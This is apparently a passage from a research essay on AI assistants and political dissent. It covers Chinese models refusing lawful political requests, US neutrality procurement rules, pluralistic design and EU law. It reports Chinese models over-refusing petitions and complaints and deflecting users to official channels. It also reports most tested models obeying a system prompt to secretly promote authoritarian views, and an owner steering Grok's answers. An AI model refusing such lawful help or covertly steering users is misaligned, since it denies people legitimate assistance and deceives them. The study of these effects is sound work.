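China's online censors deleted posts about protests and similar events, whether they supported or opposed the government, but left up a great deal of other criticism. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer Chinese models make the same distinction. They sent 216 requests in English for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity to Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

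Each request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. It either supported or opposed the government, and it asked for help with either expressing an opinion or organizing other people. Versions of a request set in different places differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Requests to the four Chinese models | Refused |
|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% |
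| Set in an invented place | 28.5% |
| Express support for the government (all places) | 23.6% |
| Express opposition (all places) | 41.7% |
| Organize people in support (all places) | 53.7% |
| Organize people in opposition (all places) | 65.7% |

Kimi gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city but declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

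Like the censors, the models are especially restrictive about collective action. They were 27 percentage points more likely to refuse a request to organize people than a request to express an opinion, while opposing the government raised the refusal rate by only 15 points. They also refused more than half of the requests to organize people in support of a government, which is hard to explain if the aim is only to silence opposition. Organizing a nonpolitical activity added just 8 points.

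But the models refused a much larger share of criticism than the censors deleted. King and colleagues found that censors removed only about 10% of critical posts on subjects such as the one-child policy. The models refused 42% of requests that only criticized a government, and two-thirds of those weren't about China. They refused 86% of the requests set in China, half of which asked for help with organizing. Even if the models refused every request for help with organizing, they must also have refused at least 72% of the requests that only expressed an opinion.

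In this respect the models are more like the crude automatic filters that King and colleagues encountered on Chinese websites. The models can distinguish criticism from organizing. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that never refused this task correctly labeled 95% of the criticism as not mobilizing anyone. One possible explanation for the refusals is that a company risks punishment if its model answers too much, but not if it refuses too much.

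Broad refusals can also deprive the government of useful information, because a citizen who can't get help writing a complaint may never send it. Complaints on Weibo helped officials predict protests and identify corrupt colleagues.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organizing was about the same, at 29 points. The difference between requests set in China and abroad was much smaller but did not disappear. Deflections, such as giving vague advice or recommending official channels, made up 23% of the models' answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counted only outright refusals would therefore miss much of the control that Chinese users experience.

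The results don't cleanly separate Chinese models from American ones. The four American models refused 23% of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. They may have treated political organizing in China as dangerous for the user, though the experiment didn't test this. Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused political and nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The Chinese models seemed to refuse more often than the American ones, by a margin about 18 points wider on political requests than on nonpolitical ones. But with only eight models, randomly reassigning the country labels would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time.

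A model can discourage dissent through what it says as well as through silence. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek's answer supported suppressing the parents who had protested. The answer also justified limits on press coverage on the grounds that false information might cause panic. This single example doesn't show how often such answers occur, but it comes closer to arguing against dissenters than any refusal does.

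People in China can't easily choose another assistant, because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and other leading Western models are unavailable too. They also have trouble telling how far the restrictions go, because only the person who asked sees a refusal.

Users outside China can avoid Chinese models, but may not know when they are using one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and carries over to models that other developers train on R1's answers. But it has not spread to the whole market, since ten of the 19 models in *InfoOps Bench* (2026) were nearly as willing to write claims critical of China as harmless ones.

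### Washington's definition of neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only LLMs built on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

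The case for the order is that companies were already steering their models. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. Nobody elected the people who made those choices, and a government has good reason not to use models that reflect those choices in its offices.

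Research supports the broader claim that models' politics differ. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favorable the descriptions were. The models differed by region of origin, and even the American ones differed significantly from one another on progressive values. An agency's choice of supplier can therefore affect the answers its staff get, though the study doesn't prove that any company intended its model's leanings.

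The order also covers only what the government buys, not what companies offer the public. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments, such as those in its system prompt, instead of removing them. Such disclosure would make it easier to detect when an owner is steering an assistant.

The case against the order is that the government defines neutrality while naming its opponents' ideas as the main threat to it. The order counts "incorporation of concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI, and gives no conservative example. A developer could reasonably worry that a balanced summary of research on unconscious bias would count as a violation. In *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, Brookings asks what the ban on such "dogmas" means in practice. Trump's own remarks at the signing were not neutral. "The American people do not want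 woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The instructions to agencies were milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask vendors for a use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results and any changes a vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets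 the memo as a demand for information that doesn't prohibit any particular model.

A government can exert more force through a contract than through a request for documents. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause that bars an AI system from favoring or disfavoring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Vendors must test for this, using pairs of prompts where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for a speech praising a Republican and the same speech about a Democrat, then compare the two. If the department finds serious bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

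The clause is evenhanded and doesn't mention DEI. It is quite a strong protection against steering by companies, since it also requires advance notice of major changes to a model. But the department approves the tests and decides what counts as bias, so the protection depends on who runs the department.

Draft procurement rules from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, could have given the government more influence over what AI assistants say. The rules would have let the government test models for bias at any time without revealing its methods, and end the contracts of vendors whose models failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A company that doesn't know how its models will be tested has a reason to keep them from saying anything the current administration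 might dislike.

The GSA revised the draft, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to its "unbiased AI principles" and other provisions in August 2026 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On October 1 the agency issued a policy it could use before completing formal rulemaking, incorporating some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon has since sent its acquisition leaders its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

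Hickok complains that the government has enforced its principles too weakly. Vendors evaluate their own models, and users' reports of bad answers usually go to the vendor. Most of the major developers already had contracts, and agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts only where that is practicable. Her organization belongs to a coalition that told the budget office that Grok violates the order, citing Grok's answers about "white genocide" and the Holocaust.

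Grok nevertheless remained on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to more than three million military and civilian personnel. A White House official had told senators that selling the government an untruthful model would bring "pretty harsh" repercussions. Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had not acted on that warning. Slow bureaucracy could explain the delay. But if officials can choose when to enforce a vague rule, they can use it to reward companies they like and threaten the rest.

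Members of the public don't use the government's versions of these assistants, and can switch to another assistant if a consumer version changes. The order could still affect them if companies find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two. Ball and Hackemann make a similar argument about companies that want access to the Chinese market. It isn't known whether any company has changed its consumer assistant because of the order.

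Federal employees have less choice, and some of them can help stop a president by refusing orders. Suppose an officer asks a government-supplied assistant whether an order to clear a square is lawful. The government that issued the order also chose the assistant and set its standard of neutrality. Nobody has shown that anyone has steered such an answer, and a clause like the Energy Department's would forbid partisan steering. But the budget office's memo exempts national security systems, where some of these questions might arise.

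### How readily models follow authoritarian instructions

Steering a model through a prompt works only if the model obeys it, and most models do. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian tendencies. It used a standard definition from psychology: submission to authority, aggression toward people an authority condemns, and strong attachment to traditional norms.

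The models first rated statements from 15 questionnaires written for people. They then discussed the same statements in their own words, chose what to do in 120 short scenarios, and answered 1,000 realistic requests, such as writing a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. All 17 agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements. But only about 1% to 8% of each model's answers to the realistic requests were authoritarian, with Grok 4.1 Fast highest at 7.7%.

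The lower figures are the better guide to what users see. Across models, ratings on the questionnaires had almost no correlation with behavior on realistic requests (0.01). The free-text discussions did better, with a correlation of 0.65, but those scores are imprecise. The AI judges who read the discussions caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, so Einwiller and colleagues corrected for both errors:

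Estimated share = (flagged share − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

For example, if the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the estimate is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%. Small changes in the judges' accuracy can change the estimate greatly. Grok's estimated rate in the discussions was 52%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 100%.

A model's country of origin didn't predict its score. The three models that stood out were Grok, the European EuroLLM and the Russian GigaChat. This is compatible with the evidence of Chinese censorship, because Einwiller and colleagues used only English prompts and measured general attitudes. A model can reject blind obedience in principle and still refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square. Buyl and colleagues found regional differences when they asked about particular political figures.

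Einwiller and colleagues then used a system prompt, which requires no retraining or special skill, to tell the models to secretly promote authoritarian views. In the free-text discussions, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian, and most went from disagreeing with the statements to agreeing with them. The same 15 also gave far more authoritarian answers to realistic requests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 resisted the prompt. Claude refused to follow it and gave slightly less authoritarian answers, while YandexGPT's answers stayed about the same. The researchers don't know why YandexGPT was unaffected. It might just be worse at following system prompts, which would be less reassuring than a refusal. Claude's refusals could protect users from a business that builds a product on the model, or from an employee who can edit only the prompt. They offer much less protection from Anthropic,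 which could retrain the model.

### Safety methods in a censor's hands

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they intend, such as by refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods can make a model withhold historical facts or promote a political party, so each improvement also helps censors. They compare three stages at which someone can intervene.

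| Stage | What the person needs | How lasting the change is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the training text | Control of training, and enormous computing power | Very: the model never learns what is missing | Chinese developers removing "problematic" text |
| Training the model to prefer some answers | Access to the model itself, and moderate to high computing power | Fairly, though further training can undo it | China's lists of prompts to refuse |
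| Adding prompts and filters to the finished product | Access to the running service, and little computing power | Not very: removing them ends the effect | Grok's prompt changes, Yi-large's vanishing answer |

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They also discuss the objection that the danger is overstated, because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban the models it dislikes, as China does, and courts in liberal democracies can block official censorship. They reply that many countries lack such protections. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech would probably stop the government from censoring AI, but it might protect an owner who manipulates his own assistant.

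These cases only partly support the idea that censors need better alignment research. The person who edited Grok's prompt used plain English, and Chinese developers still rely partly on lists of forbidden keywords. Better methods would mainly make censorship more precise. Chinese models can already distinguish criticism from organizing but often refuse both. With finer control, a government could have them help with complaints it finds useful and refuse only requests that could lead to street protests. Most users would then rarely see a refusal and might not realize that their assistant had any political limits.

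The same research can also make models harder to steer. Claude's refusal to promote authoritarian views presumably comes from alignment training too, so stopping the research could leave models more obedient to whoever writes the prompt.

### The missing evidence on citizens

Owners and governments have changed what assistants tell people. But none of these studies measured whether the changes made anyone less willing to protest, publish a criticism or refuse an order. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect an effect on opinion, at least for a while. Grok's extreme replies are a poor test of that effect, because they were so obvious that they may have made users trust it less.

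China would be a better place to look, but assistants there are only one part of a system that also deletes posts and arrests critics. To separate the assistants' effect from the rest, researchers would need to run an experiment like Chen and Yang's. They would give randomly chosen people an assistant without political limits, then track what those people do as well as what they believe. Until then, the best-documented cases will mostly be the ones that users or auditors could easily detect, and a subtle change to answers about a president could go unrecorded.

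## Designs that preserve differences between users

Unplanned convergence comes partly from how assistants work, so developers may be able to reduce it by changing the design. They could offer two assistants instead of one, or train a model to present several views. Such designs would do little against deliberate steering, because an owner who wanted to steer users could undo these changes.

### Two assistants with different jobs

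Switching between rival models adds little variety, but using two at once might add more if each has a different job. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues had 247 people write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote without AI, some got brief feedback from either Claude or ChatGPT, and some got it from both. When people used both, each assistant had its own role. On argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked the logic and evidence.

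The researchers then used a language model to extract each essay's main points, and measured how similar the points were across writers.

| Help | Average similarity of ideas | Essay quality compared with no AI (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

Using one assistant made people's ideas significantly more alike than using no AI, while using the pair of assistants left them about as varied as before. But the difference between the pair and the single assistant had a p-value of 0.065, so it may be due to chance. The single assistant's effect was also small, at 0.013.

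The people with two assistants had two different models in two different roles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the roles. Since rival models are so similar, the roles probably mattered more. If so, one model playing both roles would work just as well, without a second company's product.

Users of the pair of assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often, and people found a single assistant more helpful. One participant said the suggestions popping up from ChatGPT and then Claude were distracting and left them "less sure about my direction".

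### Questions instead of rewriting

An assistant can also ask people about their ideas instead of improving the ideas itself. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. For some participants, GPT-4.1 rewrote a short first idea. For others, it offered suggestions, or asked questions after giving them facts and analogies to think about. The rest used an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

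| Help from GPT-4.1 | Diversity of ideas | Quality, rated by experts | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| None | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |

In an exploratory analysis, Maier and colleagues compared people's first ideas with their final ones. Questions made the ideas more varied, while suggestions and rewriting made them less varied. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the assistant pointed out that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a way to detect threats. In a sample of conversations from the rewriting group, 90% of people simply accepted the rewritten version.

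In the first experiment, people using the ordinary chatbot produced ideas just as diverse as those of people using the questioning one, which complicates this result. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and ideas from the ordinary chatbot were more diverse than those from the questioning one. Maier and colleagues suggest that some of the ordinary chatbot's users in the first experiment had strayed from the task. In both experiments, questions still improved the quality of ideas compared with no AI and left them more diverse than a single rewrite did.

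Being questioned by an assistant took about as much effort as working alone, so people who use an assistant to save effort will probably prefer to have it rewrite their text.

Users may work harder if they have a reason to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 400 people write a sales pitch for a camera and offered half of them bonuses for originality and the other half bonuses for technical quality. Among people with an AI assistant, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. They kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Their pitches were still more alike than those of people without AI, and their technical quality was somewhat lower. In a smaller study of short stories, the reward had no significant effect.

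Political writing doesn't always offer such a reward. Nobody pays people who only mildly oppose a postponed election to make their letters original.

### A map of common answers

Writers can't easily avoid a common answer if they don't know that thousands of others are getting it. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that has a model answer the same request 12 times, plots the answers on a map and shades the area where they cluster. The user then moves a slider to push new text away from that area.

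The slider changes how the tool chooses each word. For each possible next word, the tool subtracts part of a smaller model's score from a larger model's score, which makes words less likely if both models score them highly. The tool also penalizes phrases that recur in the 12 answers and rules out words that would make the text incoherent.

At a strong setting, the text's distance from the center of the cluster rose from 0.18 to 0.33. The text also became less relevant, as its similarity to the user's request fell from 0.56 to 0.48, and it scored worse on an automatic measure of fluency. But 16 people who compared finished texts rated those from the strong setting as more coherent and useful than ordinary output. They didn't write with the tool themselves, so the study can't show whether it makes people's own work more varied.

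Before the researchers explained the map, only four of the 16 participants understood that the shaded area marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. People who made that mistake with a political question would move toward common answers instead of away from them. Khan and Wester recommend clearer labels.

Labels wouldn't solve two other problems. The slider moves text away from common answers, even correct ones. That may be fine for a science fiction story, but not for a question about whether the constitution lets a president postpone an election. The map shows what one model tends to write, so a citizen could learn from it that her argument is a cliché, but not how many of her neighbors agree with her.

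### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers can also train a model to handle disagreement differently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. One is "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

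| Kind of pluralism | How the assistant answers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: present the range of reasonable views | It describes three positions: expand widely, expand with exemptions, or keep current access | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may get equal space |
| Steerable: adopt a requested view | Asked to put people with limited mobility first, it argues consistently from that priority | It may reduce a group to a stereotype |
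| Distributional: match a population's views | If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% among the three positions, it gives each answer that often | It repeats popular views even when they are harmful, and somebody must choose the population |

An assistant designed to voice opinions in proportion to how often a population expresses them would rarely voice uncommon ones. In a country where people hide their opposition to the government, it would also repeat the support they pretend to feel. An assistant matched to what East Germans said in public in early 1989 would have praised the government.

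A model that matches the whole population can also make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right. If the groups were a president's supporters and opponents, an assistant could match national opinion perfectly while attributing each side's views to the other.

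Presenting the range of reasonable views seems the best of the three designs for dissent, because every user sees the objections. But its value depends on which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A new accusation against a ruler might fail both tests, and a government that controlled the list of accepted views could leave it out.

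Researchers have also studied this kind of pluralism less. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria, only four aimed to present a range of views, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup. One earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present a range of views by itself, which should be cheaper.

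Users may only modestly prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that gives balanced answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. However, participants rated single answers rather than choosing an assistant to keep using.

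Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. This definition suits the issues they chose, which depend on values rather than facts. It would work badly for questions about a president who breaks the law. If he tried to postpone an election, a plain statement that the constitution forbids it would annoy his supporters, so a vaguer answer could score as more neutral.

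A model that covers many views isn't necessarily neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more views tended to score lower on political neutrality.

### Training data that includes disagreement

Companies tune models partly by showing people several answers and recording which they prefer. If the answers are all alike, the choices reveal little about how people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith and others would want a secular one, but a company can't learn this if its model only writes secular replies.

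The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers they preferred from a set chosen to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same everyday requests to 21 models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, and the answers fit only 41% of people's preferences.

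Changing the prompt made models' answers reflect a wider range of values. When a model wrote four answers separately, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When asked to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", models included a traditional one 60% of the time. Models also learned people's differing values much better when trained on sets of answers that one model wrote this way than when trained on answers from 21 models.

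The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. Any developer can train on it, so it could help smaller companies as well as Meta, where most of the team works. But Stray and colleagues point out that the dataset contains no political prompts. A model trained on it might learn to comfort religious and secular users differently but still give everyone the same answer about a president.

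### Personalized assistants

Another way to keep users different is to give each one an assistant that adapts to them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how this would affect writing style. Each writer's style settles between the one they prefer and the one their assistant uses, while the assistant keeps learning from what people write. If all writers conform equally, the share of the difference between any two of them that survives in the long run is

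(1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

Here c is how strongly writers conform to the assistant, from 0 to 1. The degree of personalization, p, is the share of the assistant's new training that comes from its own user's writing instead of everyone's.

Suppose c is 0.6. Then 40% of the difference between two writers survives with no personalization, 57% when p is 0.5, and 100% when p is 1. In simulations with 100 writers, full personalization raised the final diversity of styles from 0.057 to 0.171. These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from data on real writers.

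The model also shows why people might conform too much if they share one assistant. Suppose each writer gives a weight of 3 to matching the assistant's clear, familiar style, 1 to keeping their own style and 2 to being different from other writers. Each will move halfway toward the assistant's style, although all would be better off if nobody moved. They move too far because they ignore how their own distinctiveness benefits others. Political letters could have the same problem. When someone lets an assistant tone down her criticism, the loss falls on readers whom the original would have encouraged, rather than on her.

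Full personalization preserves every difference in this model because each assistant copies its own user. With opinions, such an assistant would repeat whatever its user already thinks. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment points to the same trade-off, since making their assistant more sycophantic stopped it from bringing opposing camps closer together.

Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, since the user's values steer the model. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate subject, because predicting what one person likes doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people. Their distinction matters for dissent because opinions can stay varied even if every user hears only their own view. In that case, a citizen who opposes the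 president won't learn how many others do, and an official inclined to obey him won't hear a reason to refuse.

The safer choice is probably to personalize style and give everyone the same range of arguments. The model supports only this narrower kind of personalization, since it covers how people write and not what they believe. Personalizing only style would also give a company less reason to keep a record of each user's politics, which a government could demand.

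### Common ground and dissent

Some designs try to connect people who disagree. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports experiments in which Americans talked to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. Among other effects, the conversations made participants feel warmer toward the other side, though most of that warmth faded within a week.

The chatbot made it easier to start talking. The average participant would accept nearly ten minutes of thinking about their own death to avoid three minutes with a real opponent, but only about five to avoid the chatbot. Discussing immigration with the chatbot also led more people to talk to a real person from the other party. 67% chose to do so, compared with 61% of people who had discussed cats and dogs.

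In another of the experiments, people's beliefs about the other party became more accurate. Democrats had thought that the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported it. The chatbot playing a Republican was less supportive than real Republicans, but closer to the truth than Democrats' earlier beliefs. This experiment had no control group, so its result is less certain than the one about real conversations.

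More accurate beliefs could help people resist a ruler together, as in Weingast's game, because people who exaggerate how extreme their opponents are probably expect little help from them. Less hostility might also make voters fear the other party less, and so make them more willing to abandon their own party's candidate when he breaks democratic rules. But it could equally make them slower to protest when the other party's president breaks those rules. The researchers didn't test whether the conversations changed support for anti-democratic actions.

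The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, looks for agreement within a group. Each member writes an opinion, and an LLM drafts several statements meant to express what the group has in common. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that should have the most support. Members, including those in the minority, then criticize the statement, and the LLM revises it in response.

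A statement can have high average support and still leave a minority out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a measure designed to detect this in a system where AI agents act as lawmakers. Each agent rates how well a statement represents its view, and a faction counts as covered only if its average rating is at least 3.75. If factions of 60, 30 and 10 members give average ratings of 4.5, 4 and 2, the average over all members is 4.1, but the statement covers only two of the three factions. One weakness of the measure is that a longer statement can cover more factions just by mentioning more views.

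Whether common ground helps dissent depends on what people agree to. Suppose a group with members from both parties discusses the postponed election. If they agree that no president may postpone an election without the legislature's consent, both parties can defend the same rule. If they agree that the election should take place as soon as it is safe, the president can agree too, and then decide for himself when it is safe.

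A system that looks for the widest support could easily favor the second statement, because it offends nobody. Revising it after criticism would help only if the new version included the critics' objection. Publishing the objections next to the statement, with the number of people who hold each one, would protect dissent more reliably. Readers would then know what the group agreed on and how many of its members thought the president was breaking the law.

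## Rules that would preserve pluralism

An owner can abandon a pluralistic design at any time unless a rule prevents it. But a rule gives power to whoever enforces it, and a government that can order a company to correct an assistant's bias may also be able to order the company to introduce one. The table gives a rough assessment of how much each kind of rule would help against unplanned convergence and against steering, and who might abuse it.

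| Rule | Against convergence | Against steering | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risks to democracy | Little, unless regulators count small shifts | Some | Regulators who decide what counts as a risk |
| Control over how companies train models | Possibly a lot | Little | A government that wants lasting censorship |
| Published prompts and outside audits | Can measure it but not reduce it | A good deal | Officials who obtain users' conversations |
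| More competing providers | Little while models are alike | A good deal | A government that sets terms for every supplier |
| Developers' limits on helping people gain power | None | Some | The developer |
| Consultation through AI agents | Uncertain | None | Whoever runs the consultation |

### The AI Act and small shifts in opinion

Two European Union laws are relevant to AI assistants' influence. The AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them, while the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks and search engines.

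The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the LLMs behind the main assistants, became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require companies to fix problems. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

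Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled how AI editing could shift opinion on a social network. They argue that such shifts are legal and that the AI Act is unlikely to prevent them. They describe the Act as not yet in force, which is out of date for most of the duties they discuss, but their reasons don't depend on when it takes effect.

| Duty in the AI Act | Status in December 2026 | Why a small shift may escape it |
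|---|---|---|
| Document how a model was trained and tested | Enforceable | The Act doesn't clearly require tests for political lean |
| Assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the largest models | Enforceable | These are risks of large-scale harm, from cyberattacks to disinformation, and slightly biased text may not qualify |
| Add safeguards to AI intended to influence elections | Postponed to December 2027 | A tool for improving posts has a different purpose |
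| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | In effect since August | It probably doesn't cover a platform that edits users' posts |

In the worked example of posts about the postponed election, AI editing raised the average opinion in the posts from 0.45 to 0.50. Each post could still be truthful and have its author's approval. A regulator looking for false statements or illegal posts would find none, even if the network later moved the public's average opinion past the midpoint.

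A broader reading has some support. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code of practice for the largest models requires developers always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Harmful manipulation could plausibly cover a company secretly telling its assistant to defend a president. The term is harder to apply to a lean in the assistant's answers that nobody intended.

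The code offers little help with borderline cases. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes the code for mentioning democratic processes only under harmful manipulation, and in abstract language. The organization wants the code to name concrete threats, such as using AI to suppress votes. Naming more threats would make steering easier to prosecute, but the list would probably still omit a shift of a few points in average opinion.

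### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The extra duties don't apply to ChatGPT until January 2027.

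OpenAI will then have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists the risks, which include harm to civic discourse, elections, and freedom of expression and information, "including the freedom and pluralism of the media".

Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that biased editing could harm free expression, civic discourse and voting, but say researchers have yet to establish that it does. They also doubt that judges would treat such editing as a systemic risk, because biased text need not be false or misleading.

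Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, since those choices affect which publishers people see. The wording of Article 34 supports them, because it requires companies to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", which can include effects that nobody has yet proved in court.

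Their reading would protect some kinds of pluralism better than others. If ChatGPT rarely cited small news outlets, fewer people would find an outlet like Channel N, and an assessment of media pluralism should detect that. It might miss the effect of ChatGPT making a million users' letters more alike, because that harms no publisher.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this remains unsettled. In its statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI refers only to "ChatGPT search" as a service under the DSA. If that narrower view prevails, the rules could apply when a user asks about today's news but not when the user asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter about it.

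Companies write the first assessment of their own risks, and their record so far is discouraging. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined what large platforms reported about civic discourse and elections in November 2025 and found no substantive progress since their first reports. Tsirtsis and colleagues add that platforms have withdrawn from a commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

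Stronger enforcement could itself suppress dissent. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that there is no value-free way to define a risk to "civic discourse". It describes concern that Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, was encouraging platforms to suppress content considered politically objectionable. A regulator could abuse the same vague term by treating an AI assistant's frank answers about a government as a threat to public debate.

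### The Italian broadcasting case

European television law offers a clearer idea of pluralism. In 1999 the Italian company Centro Europa 7 won a license to run a national television channel, but it had no frequencies to broadcast on until 2009. Although Italy had formally allowed another broadcaster into the market, viewers had nothing new to watch during that time.

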